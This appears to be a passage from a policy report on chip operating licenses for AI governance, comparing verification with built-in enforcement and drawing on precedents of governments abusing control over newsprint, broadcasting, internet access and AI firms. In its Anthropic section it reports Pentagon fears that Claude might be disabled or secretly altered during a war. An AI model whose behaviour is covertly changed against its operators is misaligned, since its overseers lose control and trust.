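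### When punishment comes too late

Verification relies on the threat of later punishment, which would not deter everyone. A terrorist group might welcome the consequences, and a government close to building superintelligence might expect to become too powerful to punish. Scher and colleagues fear that one failure could lead to human extinction, in which case an accurate record of the violation would be of little use.

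Aarne and Petrie suggest that verification could help indirectly by keeping chips from illicit users. If states could account for their chips, terrorists would have trouble getting enough of them, and police could act against a suspicious data center. This depends on the host government being able and willing to intervene.

Remote disablement might also come too late. Running at 40% of their full rate, 200,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 35 hours. An inspectorate might not notice the run before it ended, and an authority issuing 18-day licenses could not stop it in time either, though rules built into the chips could. Licenses would be more useful against a project that lasted months, or against missing chips, which would stop working once their licenses expired even if nobody found them.

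Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the stability of verification agreements with that of agreements enforced by rules in the chips. The model treats both actions and outcomes as binary. They find that agreements could be stable with reasonable parameters, but acknowledge that these simplifications, and the simplistic way they value outcomes, limit the model.

Whether a state is deterred from cheating depends on both detection and punishment. Suppose a successful violation is worth G to the state, punishment means a loss of L, and other states have a probability p of detecting the violation in time to prevent the gain. The state expects to lose by cheating if pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means p must exceed G/(G + L). For illustration, that threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 90% if the gain is nine times larger. If the state doesn't care about punishment,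 only certain detection will deter it.

If built-in rules also blocked 90% of undetected violations, the chance of detection needed to deter someone whose gain is nine times the loss from punishment would fall from 90% to about 47%. The rules would also stop most undetected attempts by someone indifferent to punishment. This is a substantial advantage for enforcement, but a licensing authority with discretion would provide much less of it. Except in cases such as missing chips, the authority would have to find out about a violation before it could refuse a license.

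Enforcement by remote shutdown could also discourage states from joining. If a country thought there was a 2% chance each year of a wrongful shutdown, with a loss 60 times the treaty's annual benefit, its expected loss would exceed that benefit and it would do better to stay out, however well the system prevented cheating. A verification-only treaty would avoid that risk.

The calculation includes only harm to states, so an agreement that passed this test could last for decades while its members practiced selective denial at home.

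## How governments have used control of newsprint, broadcasting and internet access

The closest precedents for selectively denying chip licenses come from governments' rationing of other essentials. Newspapers need paper, television stations need a frequency, and almost everyone now depends on an internet connection, so officials who control one of these can hurt an opponent by withholding it.

Governments on several continents have used their control of newsprint, broadcasting or internet access against disfavored firms. It is harder to say how often officials with such power refrain from doing this, but that frequency matters more for a treaty that might give the power to dozens of governments.

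### Paper for newspapers

In 1935 the Mexican government set up PIPSA, a state-controlled company that imported newsprint and sold it to publishers. Its stated purpose was to provide a cheap and steady supply, and most publishers welcomed it. PIPSA's best-known refusal to sell came in 1976, after the government had helped push the editor Julio Scherer out of the newspaper *Excélsior*. Scherer founded *Proceso*, a weekly critical of the government. PIPSA would not sell it paper, but the magazine found paper elsewhere and was published anyway.

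Outright refusals seem to have been rare, perhaps because publishers knew that PIPSA could refuse them and took care not to provoke it. The number of refusals therefore probably understates PIPSA's influence. PIPSA eventually lost its power to competition after the government opened newsprint imports to other companies around 1990. The government sold PIPSA in 1998.

India rationed newsprint by law. An order of 1955 restricted imports, and another of 1962 barred publishers from using more paper in a licensing period than a government Controller allowed, according to Manupatra's *Bennett Coleman & Co. vs. Union of India* (1972). The Controller had to take account of the central government's announced import policy, according to the judgment published by the Supreme Court of India. Ministers could therefore change newspapers' rations by rewriting the policy.

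India's newsprint policy for 1972–73 limited newspapers to ten pages and stopped companies that owned several titles from moving paper from one title to another. The government said it had to share out scarce imports and give small papers a chance. The publishers of the *Times of India*, the *Hindustan Times* and the *Indian Express* were among those who sued. In October 1972 the Supreme Court held that the policy violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equality, according to Supreme Today's *Bennett Coleman And Company Ltd. Versus Union Of India*. The judges accepted that the government could ration imported paper, but not that it could use the ration to control the number of pages in a newspaper. The court had already ruled for a publisher in *Sakal Papers (P) Ltd., and Others vs. The Union of India* (1961), which concerned a law tying the number of pages to a newspaper's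 price.

India's policy did not name any newspaper, and helping small papers was a plausible aim, so the policy is weaker evidence of political targeting than the refusal to supply *Proceso*. It still shows how a general rule can burden a few large papers that criticize the government.

The 1972 judgment also left the government's power to ration newsprint in place. From April 1974 the government banned private imports of newsprint and handled all imports through a state trading company, according to a case record on the legal database TaxTMI. By the 1980s publishers were also paying import duties of 825 rupees a tonne, which they challenged in another case before the Supreme Court of India. The publishers' 1972 court victory did not protect them when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975. Officials cut the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi on the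 first night and then imposed censorship.

Venezuela's currency controls limited the supply of newsprint. Newspapers depended on imported newsprint, and from 2003 importers needed government approval to buy foreign currency at the official rate. Shortages became severe in 2013, and a state publishing company then took over most of the supply. Newspapers that criticized the government printed fewer pages, and some stopped printing, including *El Carabobeño* in 2016 and *El Nacional* in 2018.

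The Venezuelan government blamed the lack of newsprint on a shortage of dollars. The shortage was real. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and importers of food and medicine also lacked dollars. Outsiders had no good way to tell how much of a newspaper's missing paper was due to the shortage and how much was punishment for its editorials. Colombian publishers sent paper to several Venezuelan newspapers in 2014, but they could not keep doing so for years.

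A chip licensing authority could not blame scarcity, because it can sign as many files as it likes.

### Broadcast licenses that expire

Broadcasting is a closer match for chip licensing, because a station's license expires and the government can take the station off the air by not renewing it.

RCTV was one of Venezuela's most popular television networks and a fierce critic of President Hugo Chávez. In December 2006 Chávez announced that the government would not renew RCTV's concession. When the concession ran out on 27 May 2007, a new state channel took over the frequency. The government argued that it needed the frequency for public-service television and that RCTV had no right to a renewal. Chávez also accused the network of supporting the coup that briefly removed him in 2002.

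The official reason is hard to believe because the government renewed a rival network's concession that expired on the same day. The rival, Venevisión, had also opposed Chávez in 2002 but had since toned down its coverage.

RCTV continued on cable until 2010, when cable companies dropped it under government pressure. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Venezuela had punished the network for its editorial line. The court ordered the government to return the frequency, but the government did not comply.

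A current dispute in the United States tests the same kind of power in a country with independent courts. In spring 2026 Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ordered Disney's ABC network to apply early to renew its licenses for eight local television stations. ABC had 30 days to apply, although the renewals were due between 2028 and 2031, according to Bleeding Cool's *ABC, FCC Respond to Judge's Ruling in First Amendment/Licenses Lawsuit*.

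The FCC said it was investigating ABC's diversity policies, but its order for an early license review also came after President Trump and the FCC had criticized Jimmy Kimmel's ABC show for months (TV Technology, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*). Disney sued in August and argued in its filings that the FCC had passed over less intrusive ways to investigate (Katz, 2026, *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney*). At a hearing in October, Disney's lawyer compared waiting for the FCC's decision to sitting with one's "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*).

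On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan stopped the early review with a preliminary injunction and refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Lindsay (2026), in *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation and called it "not a close case". Her order is not a final judgment, she denied part of Disney's request, and the FCC plans to appeal. Carr maintains that the review concerns discrimination, which the First Amendment does not protect.

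No ABC station has gone off the air, but a threat can affect programs long before anyone loses a license. ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel for nearly a week in September 2025, months before the FCC called in the licenses. FCC chairman Brendan Carr had hinted at consequences over Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Disney, which owns ABC, is large enough to afford a long lawsuit, but the owner of one small station might have given in.

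### Regions without internet

Governments have cut off whole regions as well as particular companies. In August 2019 the Indian government shut down phone and internet services in Jammu and Kashmir, the country's only Muslim-majority state, as it revoked the state's constitutional autonomy. It used rules that allow suspensions in a public emergency or for public safety, and said it was preventing violence. The shutdown also cut off hospitals, banks and supporters of the government.

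Anuradha Bhasin, an editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the restrictions because her newspaper could not publish normally. In January 2020 the Supreme Court held that the constitution protects speech and business online. A suspension had to be necessary and proportionate, it could not be indefinite, and the government had to publish its orders so people could challenge them. The judges did not restore the service, but told the government to review its own orders. Slow mobile internet returned later that month, but 4G did not return across the region until February 2021, a year and a half after the shutdown began.

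When war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, the region lost its phone and internet connections, and later its banking and regular electricity. The state-owned Ethio Telecom was the only provider. The government blamed sabotage by its opponents, but services stayed off for most of the next two years and began to return widely only after a peace agreement in November 2022. Millions of people lost access because of where they lived, and a region lock on chips could likewise cut off users without a list of individual targets.

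The digital-rights group Access Now counts internet shutdowns worldwide. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, report at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Armed conflict triggered 125 of them. Another 64 accompanied protests or political instability, and most of those protests were against the government or led by opposition parties. Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns, usually citing national security or public safety.

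Protests against a new constitution broke out in Togo in June 2025. Authorities blocked several platforms, including Facebook and Signal, and starting in July, they slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months.

Governments also use internet shutdowns for much smaller problems. Six countries imposed 11 shutdowns in 2025 to stop students from cheating in exams. Officials who can easily turn off a service may do so even when there is no emergency.

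The total depends heavily on the counting method. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* defines a shutdown as a deliberate disruption that lasts more than an hour and affects a specific population or place. A series of cuts under one policy can count as one shutdown, so 52 disruptions during Iraq's exams appear as six. Blocking one messaging app counts the same as a complete blackout, and a block that continues into a new year counts again.

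Open countries can also look worse than closed ones. Access Now has good records for India partly because courts there have required the authorities to publish shutdown orders. In Myanmar, hundreds of local shutdowns have probably gone unrecorded. China has few recorded shutdowns partly because its permanent censorship leaves less need for them.

The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists 96 shutdowns in 14 countries from January 2025 to January 2026, less than a third of Access Now's total. Both trackers use the same basic definition, according to the Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology*, so the difference must come largely from which events each includes.

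### Punishment that shows up in data

Individual cases can't show whether a government systematically punishes its opponents, but a study of Venezuelan workers comes much closer to doing so. Over 18 months from late 2002, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote to remove Chávez. A pro-government legislator posted the signers' names online, supposedly so that people could check whether the opposition had forged their signatures.

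After Chávez won the vote in August 2004, software called Maisanta spread through government offices. An official could type in someone's identity card number and see whether that person had signed the third petition.

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the database to national household surveys by birth date, gender and place of residence, giving them a sample of about 146,000 people between 1997 and 2006. The gap in pay and employment between signers and other voters was steady until 2004, and then signers fell behind. In the journal version, Hsieh and colleagues (2011) put the loss at 5% of earnings and 1.3 percentage points of employment.

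The people listed in the software were the ones who lost earnings. In the 2009 version, people who had signed the third petition lost about 9% of their earnings, while those who had signed only the first or second had no measurable loss. Both groups had publicly opposed Chávez, so a general downturn in the kinds of jobs his opponents held would probably have hurt both. The difference suggests that officials and employers were using the database.

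The evidence still has gaps. People chose whether to sign, and signers were already better educated and better paid than other voters, though the result held when Hsieh and colleagues controlled for such differences. The data can't show whether ministers ordered the punishment or managers acted on their own. The researchers also surveyed 1,248 people in 2008, about 160 of whom had changed jobs since 2002. Only a tenth of those who had changed jobs said politics had played a part, although some refused to answer. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether companies owned by Chávez's opponents suffered too.

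The list's publisher claimed to be protecting voters from fraud. The list was then easily put to a new use, which is worrying for chip licensing. A treaty's register of chips and their owners would be better justified, but an official could search it just as quickly.

In Argentina the government used advertising money to influence newspapers. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, compared monthly government spending on advertising in each of the country's four main newspapers with the front-page space each gave to government corruption from 1998 to 2007. When spending was higher by one standard deviation, or about 260,000 pesos at 2000 prices, coverage that month was lower by 0.23 of a front page, or 18% of a standard deviation.

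The link between more government advertising and less scandal coverage also appeared within the same newspaper under the same president, so it probably wasn't just a result of governments advertising in friendly newspapers. The link disappeared for scandals that didn't involve the government, which suggests that advertising wasn't simply displacing corruption stories in general.

Di Tella and Franceschelli present the result as a correlation, which could also arise if, for instance, the government avoided placing its advertisements next to corruption stories. When they allowed for separate time trends for each newspaper under each president, the estimate fell by about 40% and was only weakly significant. The method would also miss any bias that all four newspapers shared.

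In two of the cases they describe, a government acted more openly. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* covered a bribery scandal involving the governor of Neuquén province, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising. Argentina's Supreme Court did not rule until September 2007 that this had violated the newspaper's right to free speech. In 2005 an official said that the magazine *Noticias* would receive no government advertising because of a "political decision". After the magazine sued, its private advertising fell by half even though its circulation was growing. Private advertisers may have wanted to avoid offending the government, just as a cloud company might drop a customer before any official asked it to.

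Government advertising gave less leverage over newspapers that depended on it less. It made up less than 5% of all advertising at the two largest newspapers, but 29% at the smaller *Página 12* and about 75% of advertising income for the average outlet in Tierra del Fuego province. Nieman Lab's account of the research notes that larger newspapers were less affected. The influence of government advertising may also have lasted. *El framing de la economía en la prensa local de Argentina* (2022) examined headlines in 22 newspapers during the 2017 election campaign and found that newspapers carrying national government advertisements were more likely to present national economic news favorably. A chip owner who needed an operating license would depend completely on the authority, unless the chips also had a baseline ruleset.

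### Systems that held up better

Some rationing systems gave officials little say in who got newsprint. Britain rationed newsprint during and after the Second World War, and newspapers shared out the supply through a company they owned jointly. Each newspaper's ration depended mainly on its prewar use. When the government wanted to silence the Communist *Daily Worker* in January 1941, it had to act openly, by banning the paper under emergency regulations, and Parliament debated the ban. The rationing formula put new publications at a disadvantage, and a similar rule for chips would favor established companies over startups.

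In 1972 President Richard Nixon, angry about the *Washington Post*'s reporting on Watergate, said in a recorded White House conversation that the company would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Some of his associates then helped challenge the licenses of its Florida stations. The company kept the licenses but had to pay for a long legal defense.

Courts helped in several of the other cases, but the owners' position while they waited differed a great deal.

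| Case | Government's action | Court ruling | Situation until the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC stations | Spring 2026 | November 2026 (preliminary) | Stations stayed on the air |
| Indian newspapers | 1972 | October 1972 | Newspapers had a restricted ration |
| Kashmir | August 2019 | January 2020 | Most people had no internet |
| *Río Negro* | December 2002 | September 2007 | Newspaper lost nearly all provincial advertising |
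| RCTV | May 2007 | 2015 | Network lost its frequency |

ABC could wait for an injunction because US law lets a station keep broadcasting while the FCC considers its renewal, and the FCC must hold a hearing before it refuses to renew a license. ABC won its injunction at least 12 weeks after suing. In that time, at least four successive 18-day chip licenses would have expired.

Alternative suppliers also protected the targets. *Proceso* survived because PIPSA could not stop others from giving it paper. Limiting officials' discretion can help too. After complaints about political favoritism, Tierra del Fuego issued a decree restricting officials' choice of who received government advertising, though Di Tella and Franceschelli don't say whether it worked.

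### How far the record applies to chips

These cases don't show how often governments abuse such powers. They are well known because somebody abused the power or tried to, while a license renewed on time is rarely news. If 100 governments controlled newsprint and five abused that control, a search for abuses would find only those five.

The shutdown count comes closest to a rate of use, because most governments could probably order a shutdown. Of the world's roughly 195 countries, 52 (a little over a quarter) had a recorded shutdown in 2025, and 100 (about half) have had at least one since 2016. Seven countries joined the list in 2025, about 7% of those not already on it. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* lists the seven, which include Lithuania and the United States.

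These percentages are only a rough guide to political abuse. They include shutdowns during exams, blocks on a single app and disruptions from abroad, but they omit unrecorded events. Even so, a licensing treaty with dozens of members would probably include several governments that had already cut off their own citizens' internet access. It is less certain that those governments would use chip licenses to target one company, since a shutdown usually affects everyone in an area.

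There are also reasons to expect less abuse with chips. Most newspapers don't need AI chips to publish in the way that printed ones need paper, so a government that wanted to silence one would usually have better methods. The threat is more serious for an AI company linked to the opposition, or for a region that runs its public services on local data centers.

In other respects chip owners would be more vulnerable than publishers. Colombian newspapers could send paper to *El Nacional*, but nobody can lend a device-specific license. An owner denied a license would have to rent computing power from someone else, perhaps abroad.

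Publishers and broadcasters could also invoke the right to free speech, which courts relied on when they ruled for newspapers in India and Argentina and for ABC in the United States. A company that trains medical models might have no such claim, even if the authority refused its license because of its owner's politics.

Abuse of AI chip licenses would also be harder to detect. Viewers notice when a channel disappears, and researchers abroad can detect an internet shutdown by measuring traffic, but a data center whose AI chips had stopped could keep its network connection and look normal from the outside.

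## What chip licenses would add to existing powers over AI firms

A government that wants to stop an AI company's work can already raid its data center, cut the power, audit the company's taxes or forbid others to deal with it. Chip licensing would increase the danger to disfavored firms only if it let officials do something these methods don't allow, or act more easily, more quietly or with less risk of losing in court.

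Since 2025 governments have used existing powers over AI companies and their chips. The United States put a leading AI developer on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military use of its model. China decided which of its companies could buy Nvidia chips, and the United States decided which Chinese companies Nvidia could supply. Nobody switched off any chips in these cases, so they are evidence of how officials treat AI companies but only indirect evidence about licenses.

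### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic develops the AI model Claude, which US defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

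On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

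Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Some agencies blocked Claude that day, and others followed within a week.

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban might have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power, because Amazon and Google both rent chips to the company and sell cloud services to the military. The Justice Department later described the ban much more narrowly in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But the announcement shows that a government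 can threaten an AI company's access to chips through its cloud providers without a licensing system.

Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, gave the government's reasons in a memo dated three days after the announcement. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon later dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach a model already running on military systems, but still argued that the company might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

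Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

Part of the Pentagon's original fear was that a private company could switch off AI the military relied on. Operating licenses would give the licensing authority a similar power over every company whose chips they covered.

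### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had based its designations on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued. On 27 August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded its legal powers.

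Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, and wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here." Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under the other law and reached the opposite result, refusing on 8 April to suspend it during the lawsuit. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

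The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, and that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). It also found no causal link between the company's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

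Lin's permanent injunction therefore remains in place, but the designation still applies to Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

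On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Refusing to buy from a supplier because of its terms is ordinary procurement, and the designation that survived is fairly close to that. The wider measures are harder to explain this way. Trump's order also applied to agencies with no military role, including the housing finance regulator, and Hegseth's ban covered business unrelated to defense. The evidence of political retaliation is strongest for those measures.

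The appeals court's reasoning could also affect chip licenses. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over an unpaid bill would now be a supply chain risk too. If a licensing law allowed refusals on similarly broad security grounds, American judges might be reluctant to question those refusals, especially in wartime.

Even so, the blacklisting did not stop Anthropic from developing and selling its models. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

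### China's approvals for Nvidia chips

A Chinese company that wants to buy Nvidia's more powerful chips needs the US government to license the sale and the Chinese government to allow the purchase.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, an improved version of the H100. The government was still deciding how many, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

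China granted these import licenses case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of the chips the two companies may buy under their US licenses have to stay outside mainland China.

In September China's industry ministry asked some companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 chips they planned to buy and what they would use them for. It then told some of the companies that it intended to approve the purchases, according to NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says*. Applicants for an operating license might well have to answer the same questions.

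Beijing's motives seem mainly industrial. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for technological self-sufficiency. These press reports contain no evidence that officials chose companies for their politics, but without published decisions, a political refusal could easily go unnoticed. A smaller company that heard nothing might not know whether officials had rejected it or hadn't considered it.

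A company that can't import new chips can keep using the ones it has. It can also buy Chinese chips or rent computing power abroad, although the US government announced a rule in November aimed at stopping such rentals.

### American export licenses

Trump agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 272,000 older AI chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent was allowed 150,000 of them, although the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025 as linked to China's military. Tencent had received 10,000 H200s by August, about 7% of its allowance, so Beijing seems to have been stricter than Washington.

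Washington gives both security and economic reasons. It required a sufficient domestic supply of the chips and a 25% share of the revenue, and the Commerce Department had to review each buyer for security risks. Nvidia says the review took more than six months and the approvals came with strict conditions.

The checks may have been weaker than that suggests. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the New York Times visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with a restricted private equity firm.

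The United States has also licensed particular buyers in the Persian Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they meet security and reporting requirements.

These decisions clearly favored some foreign companies, but security, revenue and diplomacy can explain them without a wish to punish a buyer for its politics. They also show how little the public may learn about a licensing system, since the figures for individual Chinese companies became public because a congressional committee released them. A department that had trouble checking dozens of buyers would probably find it much harder to review renewals for every covered chip every few weeks.

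### How refusing a license compares

The table compares these powers with refusing an operating license. The columns for blacklists and trade approvals are based mainly on the cases above. The column for raids and power cuts is mostly inference. The last column is inferred entirely from published designs, including Petrie's, because no authority yet issues such licenses.

| | Blacklist | Import or export approval | Raid or power cut | Refusal of an operating license |
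|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Same day at some agencies | Months, and only for new chips | Hours | Up to about 18 days |
| Cost to the government | Loses a supplier | Slows its own AI industry or exports | Police time, public anger | Very low |
| Precision | One company, but alarms its customers | One company | One site for a raid, often a whole district for a power cut | Any chosen set of chips |
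| Visibility | Public from the first day | Partly visible through the press and Congress | Obvious to people nearby | Visible mainly to the owner |
| Deniability | Low after officials' public attacks | Moderate | Low for a raid, moderate for a power cut | High |
| Reversibility | Injunction lifted most restrictions, but a partner had left | Officials can approve later | Power returns easily, seized chips may not | New license restarts the chips |
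| Access to a court | First injunction after 27 days | Probably weak for foreign buyers | Often before a raid, rarely before a power cut | After the chips stop, unless the law says otherwise |

Refusing a license would turn off the chips a company already owns, which a blacklist or an import ban doesn't do. Governments wouldn't need licenses for speed, since police can already stop a data center in an afternoon.

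Licensing would also shift the burden of going to court from the government to the company. In many countries, police need a judge's permission to search a company or seize its equipment, whereas a company refused a license would have to sue to get its chips restarted. This shift would matter most where judges can restrain the police.

Licenses would also make threats easier to repeat. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic had a single deadline, and after he carried out his threat he had less to bargain with. An 18-day license would give the government a new deadline about 20 times a year. The government could also restart the chips as soon as the company gave in. Officials may be more willing to use a punishment they can easily withdraw, so reversibility may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

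A government that depends on a firm has a reason not to act against it. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and officials later discussed using the company's new Mythos model. Device-specific licenses could weaken this restraint, because an authority could renew licenses for the chips that run the government's work and refuse them for the firm's other chips.

The advantage in secrecy is less certain. A company whose chips had stopped could tell its customers and the press, so the government could hide its motive more easily than its refusal to renew the license. However, the company might keep quiet for a while, hoping the delay was innocent or fearing that a complaint would make the next renewal harder.

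### An opposition-linked company that owns its chips

Suppose a company runs medical software for hospitals on its 2,000 H100 chips, and its founder pays for much of the opposition's election campaign. The government could already start a tax investigation or send in the police, but hospitals would quickly notice a raid, and the officials involved would probably have to sign documents.

If the chips ran on 18-day licenses, the company might apply for each renewal five days before the old license expired. If the authority didn't answer one of these applications, the company might suspect a political motive after two days and sue. The authority could reply that it was still reviewing the paperwork, and the chips would stop three days later when the license expired.

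If a judge orders a renewal 17 days after the company sues, as quickly as Lin acted for Anthropic, the chips will have been idle for two weeks. Renting 2,000 replacements for that time would cost about $1.3 million, at an illustrative $2 an hour each. If the court instead refuses temporary relief and takes 200 days to rule, as in Washington, the company will need replacements for 197 days, which would cost about $19 million, and it might still lose the case.

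A license requirement changes the outcome here if the country has independent courts. The company would otherwise probably keep working until the government persuaded a judge to let police seize the chips. If the government can stop the work by refusing a license, the company has to survive until a court rules. If the courts are not independent, the police could close the data center anyway, and refusing the license would mainly be easier and draw less attention.

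The company could rent chips abroad if the law allowed it to send patients' data there. It could also try to sell its own chips, which would be useless to it but valuable to any buyer the authority would license. A friend of the government could then buy them cheaply. Tax cases and raids can also force owners to sell, but a license refusal would make the chips less valuable only to the disfavored owner.

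### A newspaper that rents computing power

Suppose a newspaper pays a cloud company $20,000 a month for AI computing, which its reporters use to search leaked documents. The newspaper owns no chips, so the government would have to pressure the cloud company.

The cloud company has 50,000 chips, which bring in $2.4 million a day at $2 an hour each. An official hints that its next license renewal could take longer than usual. The newspaper pays $240,000 a year, or a tenth of one day's revenue. If the cloud company believes keeping the newspaper adds more than a 10% chance of losing a day's revenue that year, it would make more money by dropping the newspaper. This leaves out running costs and the damage to its reputation.

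The numbers are invented, but companies do react this way to political risk. The partner replaced Claude for the Food and Drug Administration contract even though the Justice Department said contractors could still use the model outside defense work.

A government can already threaten a cloud company with the loss of public contracts, tax trouble or a refused building permit. Chip licenses would let it also threaten to refuse a renewal, which would matter most for a company with no government contracts to lose. A newspaper that could prove the government had threatened its cloud company might have a legal claim in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that pressure on an organization's business partners can violate the organization's right to free speech.

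Switching to another domestic cloud company might not help the newspaper, because the same authority would license that company's chips. The newspaper could rent from a foreign company, run a smaller model on ordinary computers or have reporters read the documents themselves. Licensing would probably slow the investigation but not stop the newspaper from publishing.

### A data center in a minority region

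Finally, suppose a university in a minority region uses 1,000 H100s to run AI models for local hospitals and schools, including one in the region's own language. After protests there, the government wants to punish the region without causing a national scandal.

A government could cut off electricity or the internet, as others have done in Kashmir and Tigray, but that would also disrupt army bases, banks and loyal officials. A data center with its own generators and a local network could keep serving hospitals until its fuel ran out.

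Generators can keep chips running through a power cut, but they wouldn't help against a license refusal. The government could refuse to renew licenses for the university's chips while renewing them for those at a nearby army base. The region's lights, phones and banks would still work, so there would be less public anger and less for outsiders to notice. Device-specific licenses would add more precision to the government's existing powers over the region than to its powers over the other two targets.

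If the internet stayed on, the university would have until its licenses expired to move its work. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 140 gigabytes in a common format, and a one-gigabit connection could copy it in roughly 20 minutes. Paying for replacement chips would be harder, since renting 1,000 at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.4 million a month. Domestic cloud companies might turn the university away for the same reason they might drop the newspaper, and privacy law might keep hospital records from leaving the country.

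If the government also shut down the internet, the region would have no practical substitute. During an ordinary shutdown, hospitals could still use a data center on their local network, but refusing the licenses would take that away. The harm would depend on how heavily the hospitals relied on AI. A hospital that used it only to draft letters would manage, while one that had replaced some of its radiologists with AI might have to turn patients away.

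## Whether international key custody would stop a host government

If an international body held the signing keys, a host government could not stop a regional university's chips by ignoring a renewal request, but it could still send the police to lock the building. International key custody would remove only the quietest way of denying an owner computing power. How well this protects the owner depends on what the government would lose by acting openly and on whether the international body can resist pressure.

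### What the host government keeps

The chips and the people who run them would still be on the host government's territory. Its police could close a data center that held valid licenses, and the foreign officials who had signed the licenses could only protest.

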